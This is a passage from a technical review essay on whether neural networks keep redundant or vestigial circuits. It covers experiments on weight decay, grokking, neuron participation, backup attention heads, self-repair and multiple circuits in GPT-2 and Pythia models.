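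The network needed the memorising neurons to fit the random answers, so their survival without regularisation was not a failure to remove something unnecessary. Their loss under weight decay is more informative, because it raised the error on a third of the training data. A mechanism that adds nothing to the fit should be easier to remove than one that reduces the training error.

Batch normalisation, which also multiplies each neuron's activity by a learned weight, left the number of memorising neurons about the same, but the network gave their outputs smaller weights. Under very strong weight decay, some networks learned the general method and then lost it as their weights collapsed.

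### A circuit that shrank

Regularisation can also trim a circuit that already works. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network, which passes messages along the links of a graph, to find shortest distances from a starting point. Their training loss included an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight. Weight decay pulls less on a weight as it shrinks, but an L1 penalty pulls equally hard on small weights and can hold them at zero.

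The final circuit used 10 connections, the theoretical minimum for this task, out of the network's 18,240. On its own, it had a slightly lower test error than the full network (0.0545 against 0.0578). Removing it raised the error to nearly 22,000.

The full network was accurate on much larger unseen graphs after about 1,000 passes through the data, but these 10 connections did not work on their own until about pass 3,000. In between, the network relied on a larger circuit that gradually lost connections. In another version of the experiment, the minimal circuit appeared only after about 18,000 passes.

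He and colleagues contrast this with the vestigial circuits in the bracket networks. The extra connections were a necessary part of the general method until training found a more compact form of it, rather than a separate heuristic alongside it. A drop in the number of active connections is therefore not enough to show that a network has discarded an old rule.

The L1 penalty did not guarantee a sound method either. When He and colleagues added a second task, deciding which points can be reached at all, the network used a single circuit for both tasks. It checked whether the distance it had already calculated was small enough, rather than learning a separate search. Even testing on a large set of unfamiliar graphs did not reveal this shortcut.

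### When weight decay acts

If weight decay works by removing a memorised solution, it should have little effect before that solution exists. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) tested this by applying decay during only a quarter of a 20,000-step training run. The decay was four times as strong during this window, so the total amount matched that of a run with decay throughout.

| When weight decay was on | Accuracy on out-of-distribution data |
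|---|---|
| Never | 15.1% (chance) |
| Steps 0 to 5,000 | 15.1% |
| Steps 5,000 to 10,000 | 93.1% |
| Throughout | 91.2% |

Windows that began as late as step 12,500 also worked, so thousands of steps without decay had not locked the network into its first solution. Each result averages only three runs, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the old mechanism was gone.

The amount of weight decay also matters. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) estimated from 210 runs that transformers needed a decay coefficient of at least about 0.016 to grok modular addition within the training time allowed. With less decay they only memorised the training data, and with far too much they collapsed.

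Once the general method has formed, it may no longer need weight decay. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) continued training a transformer that had grokked a bracket task. In this experiment, decay kept the method compact but was not needed to keep it working. Turning decay off lowered accuracy by only 0.009, although the attention heads drifted back towards patterns tied to particular positions.

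*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) found the reverse in modular addition. The researchers extracted a "core", a small set of directions in the network's activity that was both necessary and sufficient for the task. The core grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 when weight decay was left on after grokking, but stayed compact when decay was turned off. Weight decay penalises large weights, and sometimes the penalty is lowest when a computation is spread over more of the network. Increasing weight decay therefore doesn't reliably consolidate mechanisms.

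### Why some neurons drop out

*Grokking Can Be Steered* gives the most detailed account of which neurons a network stops using. The networks learned addition modulo 31 and had 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. The researchers measured the combined size aⱼ of the weights leading out of each neuron j, and calculated

participation = (Σⱼ aⱼ)² / (n · Σⱼ aⱼ²),

where n is the number of neurons. Participation is 1 if all neurons have equally large outgoing weights and 1/n if only one neuron has any. Multiplying it by n gives an effective number of neurons.

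By pass 100 the networks had fitted their training data, and participation was at least 0.997. Accuracy on unseen sums reached 95% between passes 1,250 and 1,500. By then participation had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67, and it changed by at most 0.05 over the rest of the 20,000 passes. The networks therefore stopped using many neurons after they had fitted the training data but before they generalised fully. At the end of training, the first hidden layer had about 154 effective neurons, and 84 of its 256 neurons had outgoing weights less than a tenth of the average.

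The researchers then rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights at every training step, setting it to the layer's average size without changing its direction. The effective number of neurons rose to 254. The training loss stayed within a few per cent of its earlier value, but accuracy on unseen sums fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Networks trained with and without rescaling added numbers by the same method, which treats the numbers as angles and combines waves of a few frequencies, so the extra neurons did not carry a second algorithm.

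Measures based on what the neurons do showed the same change. The researchers removed each neuron in turn and recorded the effect on the correct answer's logit. Participation measured this way was 0.42 with ordinary training and 0.80 with equalised gradients.

These results depend on how weight decay enters the update. The ordinary networks used Adam with the decay added to the gradient, so for a weight w with gradient g, Adam received g + λw, where λ is the decay coefficient. Even when this sum is tiny, Adam takes a step of nearly full size. If g is much smaller than λw, most of that step shrinks the weight.

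If the learning rate and the decay coefficient λ are both 0.001 and a weight no longer gets any gradient from the loss, decay applied directly to the weight would take about 690,000 steps to halve it. If the decay passes through Adam instead, a weight of 0.1 could halve in about 50 steps.

This is why, according to the paper, a neuron stays in use only while its gradient is large relative to the rest of its update. The researchers tested this by changing the gradient and the rest of the update separately.

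| Change to each neuron's update | Participation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.606 |
| Gradient equalised, decay unchanged | 0.993 |
| Gradient unchanged, decay rescaled to give the same ratio | 0.993 |
| Gradient and decay rescaled together | 0.574 |

The layer's concentration depended only on the ratio of each neuron's gradient to its decay. The gradients in the last row were equal in size, but the layer was as concentrated as before because each neuron's decay had changed by the same factor as its gradient.

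A small error signal therefore doesn't preserve a circuit when another term keeps acting on it. The effect nearly vanished with AdamW, which applies decay directly to the weights, because participation was already 0.91 without equalisation. In a language model with 30 million weights, 24% of the neurons in certain layers were nearly unused under Adam with the decay added to the gradient, but only 0.9% were under AdamW. Whether weight decay removes weak neurons thus depends partly on how the optimiser applies it, which papers may not mention.

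This detail may matter for the bracket networks, which were trained on a million strings at a learning rate of 0.0001. Decay coefficients as low as 0.001 were enough to eliminate the first-symbol rule. Even with one step per string, decay applied directly to the weights would have shrunk them by only about 10%, too little to erase an established circuit. The decay must have either acted through the optimiser or had a small effect that decided between mechanisms that were already closely matched.

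How much a network used its neurons could also still change after grokking. When the researchers started equalising the gradients of a network that had already grokked, participation rose from 0.60 to more than 0.95 within 300 passes. After the reverse switch, participation changed much more slowly, falling from 0.99 to 0.72 after 30,000 passes, and was still falling. When the training rule stayed the same, participation changed little in either kind of network over 200,000 passes. The number of neurons a circuit uses therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the task.

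### Tolerance of damage and ease of pruning

Spreading a computation over more neurons has advantages and disadvantages. The researchers compared the ordinary, concentrated networks with the equalised ones by deleting neurons from the first hidden layer without retraining.

| Test | Concentrated network | Spread-out network |
|---|---|---|
| Most damaging neurons deleted before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
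| Share of neurons removable, smallest weights first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Passes needed to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |

The spread-out network was less impaired by the loss of its most important neurons. The concentrated one was easier to prune, because many of its neurons contributed almost nothing. It also learned subtraction faster, and these nearly unused neurons accounted for about two-thirds of that advantage. Learning subtraction from scratch took 1,410 passes, no more than the spread-out network needed, so that network gained nothing from its earlier training on addition.

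A network with equal weights can still have far more neurons than it needs. By searching for the least harmful deletion at each step, the researchers could remove 160 of the 256 neurons from the spread-out network and 191 from the concentrated one while keeping accuracy at 90%.

### One working strategy replacing another

In most of these experiments, a general method took over from memorisation. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a switch between two strategies that both work. They trained two-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each input showed two characters with their labels, followed by a third of the same kind as one of them.

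One strategy is to find the matching character and copy its label, which is a form of in-context learning. The other is to remember from training which label belongs to each kind of character and pick that label from the two shown. Singh and colleagues distinguished the strategies by swapping the two labels, so that copying and memory gave different answers. They also tested new labels, which the model could get right only by copying.

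The network learned to copy before it learned to answer from memory. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and by the end memory alone determined the answers. The network had lost the ability to use new labels, which suggests that the copying strategy was gone and not just overridden by memory. The training recipe lists Adam and no weight decay, so weight decay does not seem to have caused the change.

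Singh and colleagues found out how the switch happened by combining layers from different points in training. Replacing the second layer with its final version made little difference to behaviour at any stage after the copying circuit had formed, but freezing the first layer stopped any further change in strategy. The second-layer attention heads thus served both strategies, while the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous position to attending to their own, so the copying circuit could not remain intact.

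The shared layer also helped networks learn copying, the strategy that was eventually replaced. Networks struggled to learn copying from examples that only copying could solve, but learned it quickly when given the second layer of a network that had ended training with the memory strategy. But once a network had fully learned the memory strategy, further training on data that allowed both strategies did not produce copying. This fits gradient starvation, since the memory strategy already accounted for the examples.

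A small mathematical model reproduces the sequence. Let A be the error of the copying mechanism and B the error of the memory mechanism. The loss is

(A + μ) · B + α‖a‖²‖d‖²,

where the vector a belongs only to copying, d belongs only to memory, and both mechanisms share two further vectors. The double bars denote a vector's length. Copying learns faster because a is shorter, with 20 entries against 160 in d.

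When copying is perfect, A is zero, and the error signal for memory is multiplied by μ. If μ is zero, memory receives no error signal and copying stays, but if μ is positive, copying leaves some loss behind and memory continues to improve. Once B reaches zero, the first part of the loss no longer supports copying, and the last term pulls a towards zero, like weight decay that gets stronger as the successor grows. The model shows how competition can remove an older mechanism, but it assumes that competition instead of deriving it from the network.

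In ordinary training, the matching characters were different handwritten examples, which made copying slightly less reliable. When Singh and colleagues used exactly the same image both times, copying persisted, as the model had predicted. In networks with 12 layers, copying declined much more slowly than usual and had not fully faded by the end of training.

A new strategy can also take control of a network's answers without evidence that the old one has been removed. In a variant of their parity task, Chou and Hoang used a shortcut that checked only whether the *first* number was odd or even. When this shortcut was right 90% of the time, their largest networks learned the full rule in 77% of runs, the same rate as for the shortcut based on the largest number. The test examples all contradicted the shortcut, so it no longer controlled the answers, but a weakened version could have remained.

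### Large learning rates

A high learning rate may remove a shortcut even without weight decay. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* compared learning rates on images that combined an easy shortcut with a harder, fully reliable feature. The shortcut failed on 2.5% or 10% of the training images. Most of the networks were trained, without weight decay or an L1 penalty, until they classified every training image correctly.

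Across several datasets and types of network, higher learning rates gave better accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer helped, until training became unstable. Networks trained at higher learning rates also kept more of their accuracy when the researchers deleted neurons. In a task with separate inputs for the shortcut and the better feature, networks trained at a high learning rate relied first on the shortcut and later on the better feature.

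The researchers suggest that fast-growing logits lead to large updates, which break up the part of the network that implements the shortcut. Once a network follows the shortcut, scaling up its logits makes it confidently wrong on the exceptions. The loss on each exception grows roughly in proportion to the scale, while the loss on the other images shrinks exponentially, so the exceptions come to dominate the loss on each batch. With a small learning rate, a network could instead keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

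The error signal from one exception cannot exceed 1, however large its loss. The exceptions therefore gain influence mainly because the signal from the other images fades, as in the shortcut saturation described by Chou and Hoang. In support of their explanation, the researchers found that accuracy was higher when the exceptions' peak share of a batch's loss during training was larger. This is a correlation, and they describe their account as far from complete.

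Easier pruning is also weak evidence that the shortcut circuit is gone. A network can become easier to prune because its one algorithm uses fewer neurons, as happened in the modular-addition networks. In these datasets, the shortcut also failed on some training images, so the loss itself pushed the network to rely on it less.

### Removal, shrinkage and neither

The evidence for removal is strongest where researchers tracked the neurons or attention heads directly. The bracket result is weaker because it is based on behaviour, but it is the closest match to the persistence argument because the leftover rule did not harm performance on the training data.

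| Intervention | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay in the network multiplying three numbers | Most memorising neurons shrank towards zero | Removed |
| Weight decay or dropout with random training answers | Wave-like neurons replaced memorising ones | Removed |
| Continued training on handwritten characters | Memory took over some of copying's parts and the rest changed function | Removed |
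| Weight decay in one-layer bracket networks | The first-symbol rule disappeared from behaviour | Probably removed |
| L1 penalty on shortest paths | The working circuit fell to 10 connections | Shrunk |
| Decay added to Adam's gradient in modular addition | The effective number of neurons fell to about 154 | Shrunk |
| Large learning rates | Networks relied less on the shortcut | Weakened, removal not shown |
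| Batch normalisation with random training answers | Memorising neurons remained, with smaller output weights | Neither |
| Equalised gradients in modular addition | The same algorithm spread over 254 effective neurons | Neither |
| Continued decay after grokking modular addition | The core grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions | Neither |

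## Redundant mechanisms found inside trained language models

Language models learn from ordinary text, with no planted shortcut and no known point at which one method should replace another. Researchers studying the internals of some of these models for other reasons found many overlapping mechanisms. Many small rules contribute to the same answer, and some attention heads take over when an experimenter switches others off. Only part of this overlap supports the persistence argument, which requires that a model keep several mechanisms when fewer would do.

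### Arithmetic from many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* examined how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The researchers used activation patching to find the components involved. They ran a model on one prompt, replaced a single component's output with its output from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama3-8B, one of the four, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt. In the second half of the network, MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, then raise the logit of the answer.

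To test this circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every other component with its average over arithmetic prompts. They scored the correct answer's logit relative to the model's highest logit. On this score, the circuit recovered 96% of the difference between the intact model and one with every component averaged out. Within the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

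Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one of the two numbers, such as being even, and pass this information to later layers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. The matching was fairly loose, since it required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron most and the prompts the rule covers.

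The model arrives at 158 because many rules each raise that answer's logit a little. No single rule determines the answer. A rule that places it between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates, and adding a rule that it is even leaves 16. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts it covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The other rules were still enough for most prompts. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

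The rules therefore overlap but are not copies of one another, and the model needs many of them. They are redundant only compared with a general method of addition or subtraction, which the researchers did not find. In terms of the persistence argument, this looks more like a failure to learn the better method than a failure to remove old rules.

A vanished error signal can't fully explain that failure, because Llama3-8B still gets some sums wrong. When a wrong answer has the highest logit, the correct answer's probability is below 0.5, so the error signal is above 0.5. Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of rules didn't cause the errors. However, the matching neurons raised the correct answer's logit slightly less on the prompts it got wrong.

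The researchers also tracked the rules through the training of Pythia-6.9B, using copies of the model that its developers saved during training and released. They started at step 23,000, the first copy they examined that was good at arithmetic, and checked every 10,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000. The final set of rules built up gradually. At each point, the neurons that would still follow the same rule at the end supplied an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution, and the rest became vestigial.

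Ordinary pretraining therefore removed some rules, though mostly less important ones. The count of losses also includes neurons that switched from one rule to another. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage, so from step 23,000 onwards there was no sign of a different method that the rules had replaced.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum, and the other computes its last digit. Neither could produce 95 alone, so the pathways aren't redundant.

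### Board patterns in Othello

Othello-GPT is a network with 25 million weights that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from sequences of random legal moves. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces, and 1,036 board patterns can make a move legal. Researchers found that single neurons in three of the network's later layers detected 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons tracked how far the game had progressed, which helps because corner and edge moves are rarely legal early on.

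Their best guess was that the network relies on many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm, because such an algorithm could exist alongside the neurons they identified.

A compact algorithm may also be hard for this kind of network to carry out. Computing which pieces a move flips requires the board state before that move. But the network finishes computing the board after move 19 only in its later layers, and the early layers that process move 20 have no access to that result. Many rules that are each usually right may therefore be a reasonable solution for the architecture rather than a stage that training failed to get past.

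### Backup heads and self-repair

GPT-2, an early language model, contains attention heads that seem to serve as backups for other heads. Kevin Wang and colleagues found them in 2022 while studying sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Certain heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers ablated these heads, heads in later layers that had done little on this task copied the name instead.

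However, Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that the backup heads sometimes copy names in more general text. They also copy names in the test sentences if they receive the input that normally goes to the main heads. Since the backup heads are useful elsewhere, their survival doesn't require a vanishing gradient.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers of a model with 7 billion weights. The model completed factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). For each layer, the researchers measured how much its output added directly to the logit of the model's answer, and how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. Without compensation, it should be at least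 as large, because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more, and some later MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit now lowered it less. These changes only partly compensated for the ablation. The model had been trained without dropout, so training had never required it to work with missing components.

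Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the 0.3 difference. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but it varied too much between heads and tokens to be described by a single percentage. On some tokens, the correct logit rose after ablation.

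Some of this repair comes from arithmetic alone. Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total. Before calculating the logits, the model divides this total by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the total's length. Removing a head usually makes the total shorter, so the new factor, S′, is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component reacts, the change in the correct logit is

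(S/S′ − 1) · (original logit) + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct contribution).

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.30 and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been restored, although no other component has changed its output.

When researchers ablated one head in Pythia-160M by replacing its output with its output from unrelated text, the scaling factor fell on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. When they set the output to zero instead, the factor fell on every token.

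Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, averaged over many layers. Elsewhere they give the figure as up to 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the example where 0.3 of 0.5 was repaired, 30% of the direct contribution would be 0.15, or half of the repair. They treat the number as a rough guide, partly because they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average.

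Self-repair can also come from neurons that partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both effects and the logit falls by only 0.3. In the final MLP layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. This neuron was often a cancelling neuron that had become less active.

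No second mechanism takes over the first one's job in either of these cases. Only compensation like that of the backup heads is evidence of spare capacity, so a small drop after ablation is weak evidence of a redundant circuit. Spare capacity isn't universal. The search for a replacement animacy circuit found none that worked, and Rushing and Nanda observed informally that heads which continue repeated sequences don't seem to be repaired.

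### Several circuits for one task

The strongest claims of redundancy come from a search for different circuits within the same model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) treated GPT-2 as a graph of about 32,500 connections, each carrying one component's output to another. They looked for small sets of connections that could still choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John when every other connection was set to zero. After finding one such circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

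On a task that required choosing the right name, Chen and colleagues found two circuits that were correct every time. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. On eight other language tasks, the same procedure produced pairs of accurate circuits that had between 5% and 11% of their combined connections in common. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, but for the name task, two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 connections, roughly half the actual overlap.

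When Chen and colleagues deleted either circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's connections were still in place. This makes it hard to accept their conclusion that several mechanisms operate side by side in the intact model, unlike backup heads, which become active only after damage. Either the few shared connections are essential or the rest of the model interferes with what remains. The search also favoured circuits whose deletion would break the model, so it did not target independent backups.

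Repeated searches on the name task found twenty circuits that together used 7,382 different connections but shared only 11. A circuit with only those 11 connections chose the right name more than 90% of the time. Three of them, which form a chain from the input through one MLP layer and one attention head to the output, reached 86.7%.

Removing any one of these three connections left the full model at least 99.8% accurate, but removing any two reduced its accuracy to about 31%. Cutting one connection already breaks the chain, so the drop after a second cut must involve other routes through the same connections. Chen and colleagues also found accurate circuits without the core, but only when they treated the two possible name orders as separate tasks.

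A single computation spread over many connections can yield a large number of valid circuits. Suppose 20 connections each add 1 to the correct name's lead over the wrong one, and a circuit counts as valid if it keeps a lead of 5. Any five connections are enough, so there are 15,504 valid five-connection circuits, and up to four of them can have no connections in common. Yet training may have strengthened all 20 connections together, on the same examples and with the same error signal. The number of circuits depends on the cut-off the researcher chose. Chen and colleagues prove a more general version of this point, assuming, among other things, that contributions are roughly additive.

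In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether different circuits do different things. They had five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a sequence, as in predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They used five sets of words, four from different frequency bands and one mixed, and extracted three circuits per set from each model, for a total of 75. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger, which could suggest that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

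But circuits from one band also worked on the others. In the four models with more than 70 million weights, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between bands didn't disrupt the copying either. Repeated extractions from a single band also produced different circuits, so the extraction method caused much of the variation.

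That method removes a connection if doing so changes the model's output by less than a set amount. If either of two connections could do a job, the method removes the one it tests first, which makes the other necessary. Chen and colleagues saw the same sensitivity when they changed only the order in which the method tested attention heads in GPT-2. The resulting circuits shared 174 of their 608 combined connections.

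Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether their tests could detect separate mechanisms by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the tests detected the difference. The result for the Pythia models is therefore fairly good evidence of a single copying mechanism, although the tests might miss differences inside a component or between positions in the text.

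Finding several circuits is therefore not enough to show that a model learned several mechanisms. The evidence would be stronger if the circuits disagreed on some inputs, as in the bracket experiments, or if training checkpoints showed that one circuit appeared well before another.

### Changes during the training of Pythia-1B

Pythia-1B provides some evidence that a mechanism can become more compact during ordinary pretraining. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how the model completes nested brackets. They measured the logit of the correct closing bracket minus that of a wrong one. They switched off all 144 attention heads and MLP layers, then restored them one at a time until this difference reached 80% of its value in the intact model.

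With two types of bracket, this took 24 components at step 1,000, 22 at step 4,000, 16 at step 16,000, 17 at step 32,000 and 13 at step 143,000. Some components that contributed early became slightly harmful. Ablating one head in layer 7 lowered the signal by 0.28 at step 1,000, but raised it by 0.24 at step 32,000 and by 0.05 at the end. A second head in that layer contributed 0.24 at step 3,000, but removing it at the end raised the signal by 0.03. A third head had no useful effect at step 1,000 but contributed 0.22 at the end.

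Ji and colleagues measured redundancy more directly by ablating the eight heads in the first layer, one at a time and then all together, using four types of bracket. If the heads can substitute for one another, removing all eight should do much more damage than the total from removing each one separately.

| Training step | Fall in signal, all eight heads removed | Sum of the eight separate falls |
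|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, the intact model's signal was 3.55. Removing the heads one at a time had almost no effect in total, but removing them together eliminated most of the signal. By the end of training, the total effect of the separate removals was close to the effect of removing the heads together, while the intact model's signal was almost unchanged at 3.54. The heads had largely stopped compensating for one another. Training had not removed them, since removing them one at a time reduced the signal more than before.

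The effects in the table depend on how the researchers removed the heads. In a separate test on the final model, setting all eight outputs to zero lowered the signal by 1.78, but replacing each output with its average for that position in the text lowered it by only 0.14. Much of what the heads contributed on these artificial strings was therefore the same at a given position, whatever the brackets were.

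The number of components could also have fallen for several reasons. Adding components one at a time is not guaranteed to find the smallest set, and the rise from 16 to 17 suggests some noise. The 80% threshold leaves a fifth of the signal unexplained, so many other components may still contribute a little. The count could have fallen because a few components became dominant while the others did not change.

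A component isn't necessarily a leftover just because removing it improves accuracy. The output of each of the last three MLP layers includes evidence against the correct bracket, and removing that part from any one layer raises accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points. Ji and colleagues nevertheless consider these layers part of the working circuit. The evidence comes from one model and one artificial task, and it doesn't identify what caused the changes.

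### Whether language models reach low loss

The persistence argument applies once a network has fitted its training data and the error signal has become small. Language models never reach that point for text as a whole. Their average loss stays well above zero, partly because most text could continue in more than one way. If the average loss is 2, for example, the typical probability a model assigns to the token that comes next is e^(−2), or about 0.14.

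But a high loss doesn't guarantee that there is anything left to learn. In Othello-GPT's training games, each move was chosen at random from the legal ones. With ten legal moves, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 0.1, so the loss is 2.3 and the error signal is 0.9 on every move. The average gradient for a move's logit is the predicted probability minus the true frequency. Here that difference is zero, so the updates from different games cancel out. The same happens when a language model correctly predicts that two words are equally likely.

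A model can also predict some tokens almost perfectly while its average loss stays high. If it gives the correct token a probability of 0.999 in half of all cases and has a loss of 4 in the other half, its average loss is about 2, but the error signal on the predictable half is only 0.001. A circuit that matters only for such tokens, perhaps one that copies names or closes brackets, could be nearly as starved of gradient as one in a small network that has fitted all its data. The low-loss premise can therefore hold for one skill while the model is still learning others.

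Pythia-1B had not fully learned bracket completion by the end of training, so its changing circuit doesn't show what happens after a task has been fully learned. With four types of bracket, the final model's loss on closing brackets was 1.38. A perfect predictor would have had a loss of about 0.53, because a new opening bracket was also legal at 89% of these positions, and the strings contained one 45% of the time when both choices were legal. These strings were not the model's training text, though, so the loss on them is only a rough guide to the signal it received in training.

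The weights behind a skill may keep changing after the model has mastered it. The earlier calculations of starvation covered weights that affect only solved examples, but a first-layer attention head helps predict almost every token. The error signal is 500 times as strong when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 as when it gives it 0.999, so harder tokens largely determine how a shared head changes. These updates could weaken an old rule, or preserve it because another prediction depends on the same weights.

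Adam does little to restore the influence of the easy tokens, because the gradient it rescales for shared weights comes mostly from tokens the model still predicts badly or can't predict at all. The unpredictable tokens also add noise that doesn't fade as training continues. This noise can move weights between equally good solutions, as it does in the theory of training with noisy targets, so a skill's circuit can change even when its error signal is small.

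## Whether redundancy is a leftover or is rewarded by the loss

The persistence argument holds that overlapping mechanisms remain in trained networks because the gradient vanished before anything could merge them. But if a circuit can keep changing after its error signal has become small, the overlap need not be a leftover. It could also arise because each extra mechanism lowers the loss a little, because the architecture can't easily carry out a more unified method, or because noise during training makes backups useful.

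### Independent evidence

The main argument that the loss rewards having several mechanisms comes from the essay on parallel circuits, which gave the example of noses and ears. Logits behave like log odds, so adding the logits of two circuits multiplies their odds. If each circuit alone gives odds of 100 to 1 on the correct answer, two together give odds of 10,000 to 1 and a loss of about 1/10,000. Three give odds of 1,000,000 to 1 and a loss of about 1/1,000,000.

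This multiplication assumes that the circuits make errors independently. If they always fail on the same examples, their agreement adds no information, and the true odds stay at 100 to 1. According to the essay, this kind of addition stops working once the network or its features become complicated.

The figures also apply only to examples that every circuit gets right. A circuit whose odds really are 100 to 1 is wrong on one example in 101, so two independent circuits disagree on about 2% of examples. Their logits cancel on those examples and the loss is 0.69, so the disagreements account for most of the average loss.

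| Independent circuits | Loss when all are right | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0016 |

The disagreements also supply the gradient for learning another circuit. Once the network has two circuits, the average gradient on the strength of a third is about 0.0098, compared with 0.49 before the network had learned anything. This is a 50-fold reduction, but the loss still favours learning the third circuit. An exact copy of one of the first two gets no gradient, because that circuit is already at its best strength. If the network memorises the examples on which its circuits fail, most of the gradient on the third circuit disappears too.

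An extra mechanism can lower the loss even if it changes no answers. In the coloured-digit experiment, a network that made the best use of colour alone would have a training loss of 0.42. Adding shape would lower this to 0.35 but leave accuracy at 85%, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would call shape redundant.

According to the essay, regularisation also leads networks to learn *more* parallel circuits instead of consolidating them. Inflating the logits lowers the loss but requires large weights, which are penalised, so the network can lower the loss with a smaller penalty by adding another circuit.

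The earlier calculation for identical paths supports this only in part, because splitting a margin between paths reduces the weight norm only if each path has a single weight. The argument is stronger for circuits that correct one another's errors, because a second circuit raises the margin on inputs where the first is weak.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) uses modular addition as an example, where each circuit represents numbers as angles on a circle. The paper explains that a slowly turning circle gives a peak too flat to single out one answer, while a fast one gives several peaks. Combining the circles leaves one clear peak, so a network that merged them into a single circle would lose precision.

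Some evidence from language models fits the same account. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Llama-2 7B in which several pathways promoted the answer at once during step-by-step reasoning, drawing on different parts of the text, such as the question, the worked examples and the model's own reasoning. Bayat Makou and colleagues treat these pathways as interchangeable, but pathways that draw on different parts of the text may fail on different inputs.

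### Fractured representations

Kumar and colleagues explain redundancy by the order in which a network learns. They call a representation fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces, and entangled if changing one piece disturbs unrelated behaviour. The ancestors of their evolved skull-drawing network had left-right symmetry long before they drew anything like a skull, and later features built on that symmetry. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted directly to the finished picture. It learned the two halves separately, and its internal patterns became symmetric only at the output.

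Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models fracture arithmetic in a similar way. A model is trained on calculus problems before it can do arithmetic reliably, so it may learn separate arithmetic rules for calculus.

Gradient starvation can't explain how such pieces form, because the error is still large then. It also can't explain why each piece survives. Only one piece draws the left half of the skull, so any damage to it would raise the loss and restore a gradient that repairs it. A small gradient could at most explain why the network never replaces both pieces with one. Kumar and colleagues expect such a replacement to be difficult, if it is possible at all, though they allow that grokking, more data, or pruning followed by retraining might achieve it.

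The loss doesn't reward this kind of fracture either. The unified and fractured networks in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) produce identical outputs, so any loss that depends only on the outputs is the same for both.

The behavioural evidence from language models is thin. GPT-3 correctly added up the objects in all three trials with pencils, pens and erasers, but got the same sum wrong in all three trials with chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign of separate counting procedures, but a single procedure that handles some words badly would produce the same errors. GPT-4 gets both right, which could mean that it unified the procedures or just that it covers more cases.

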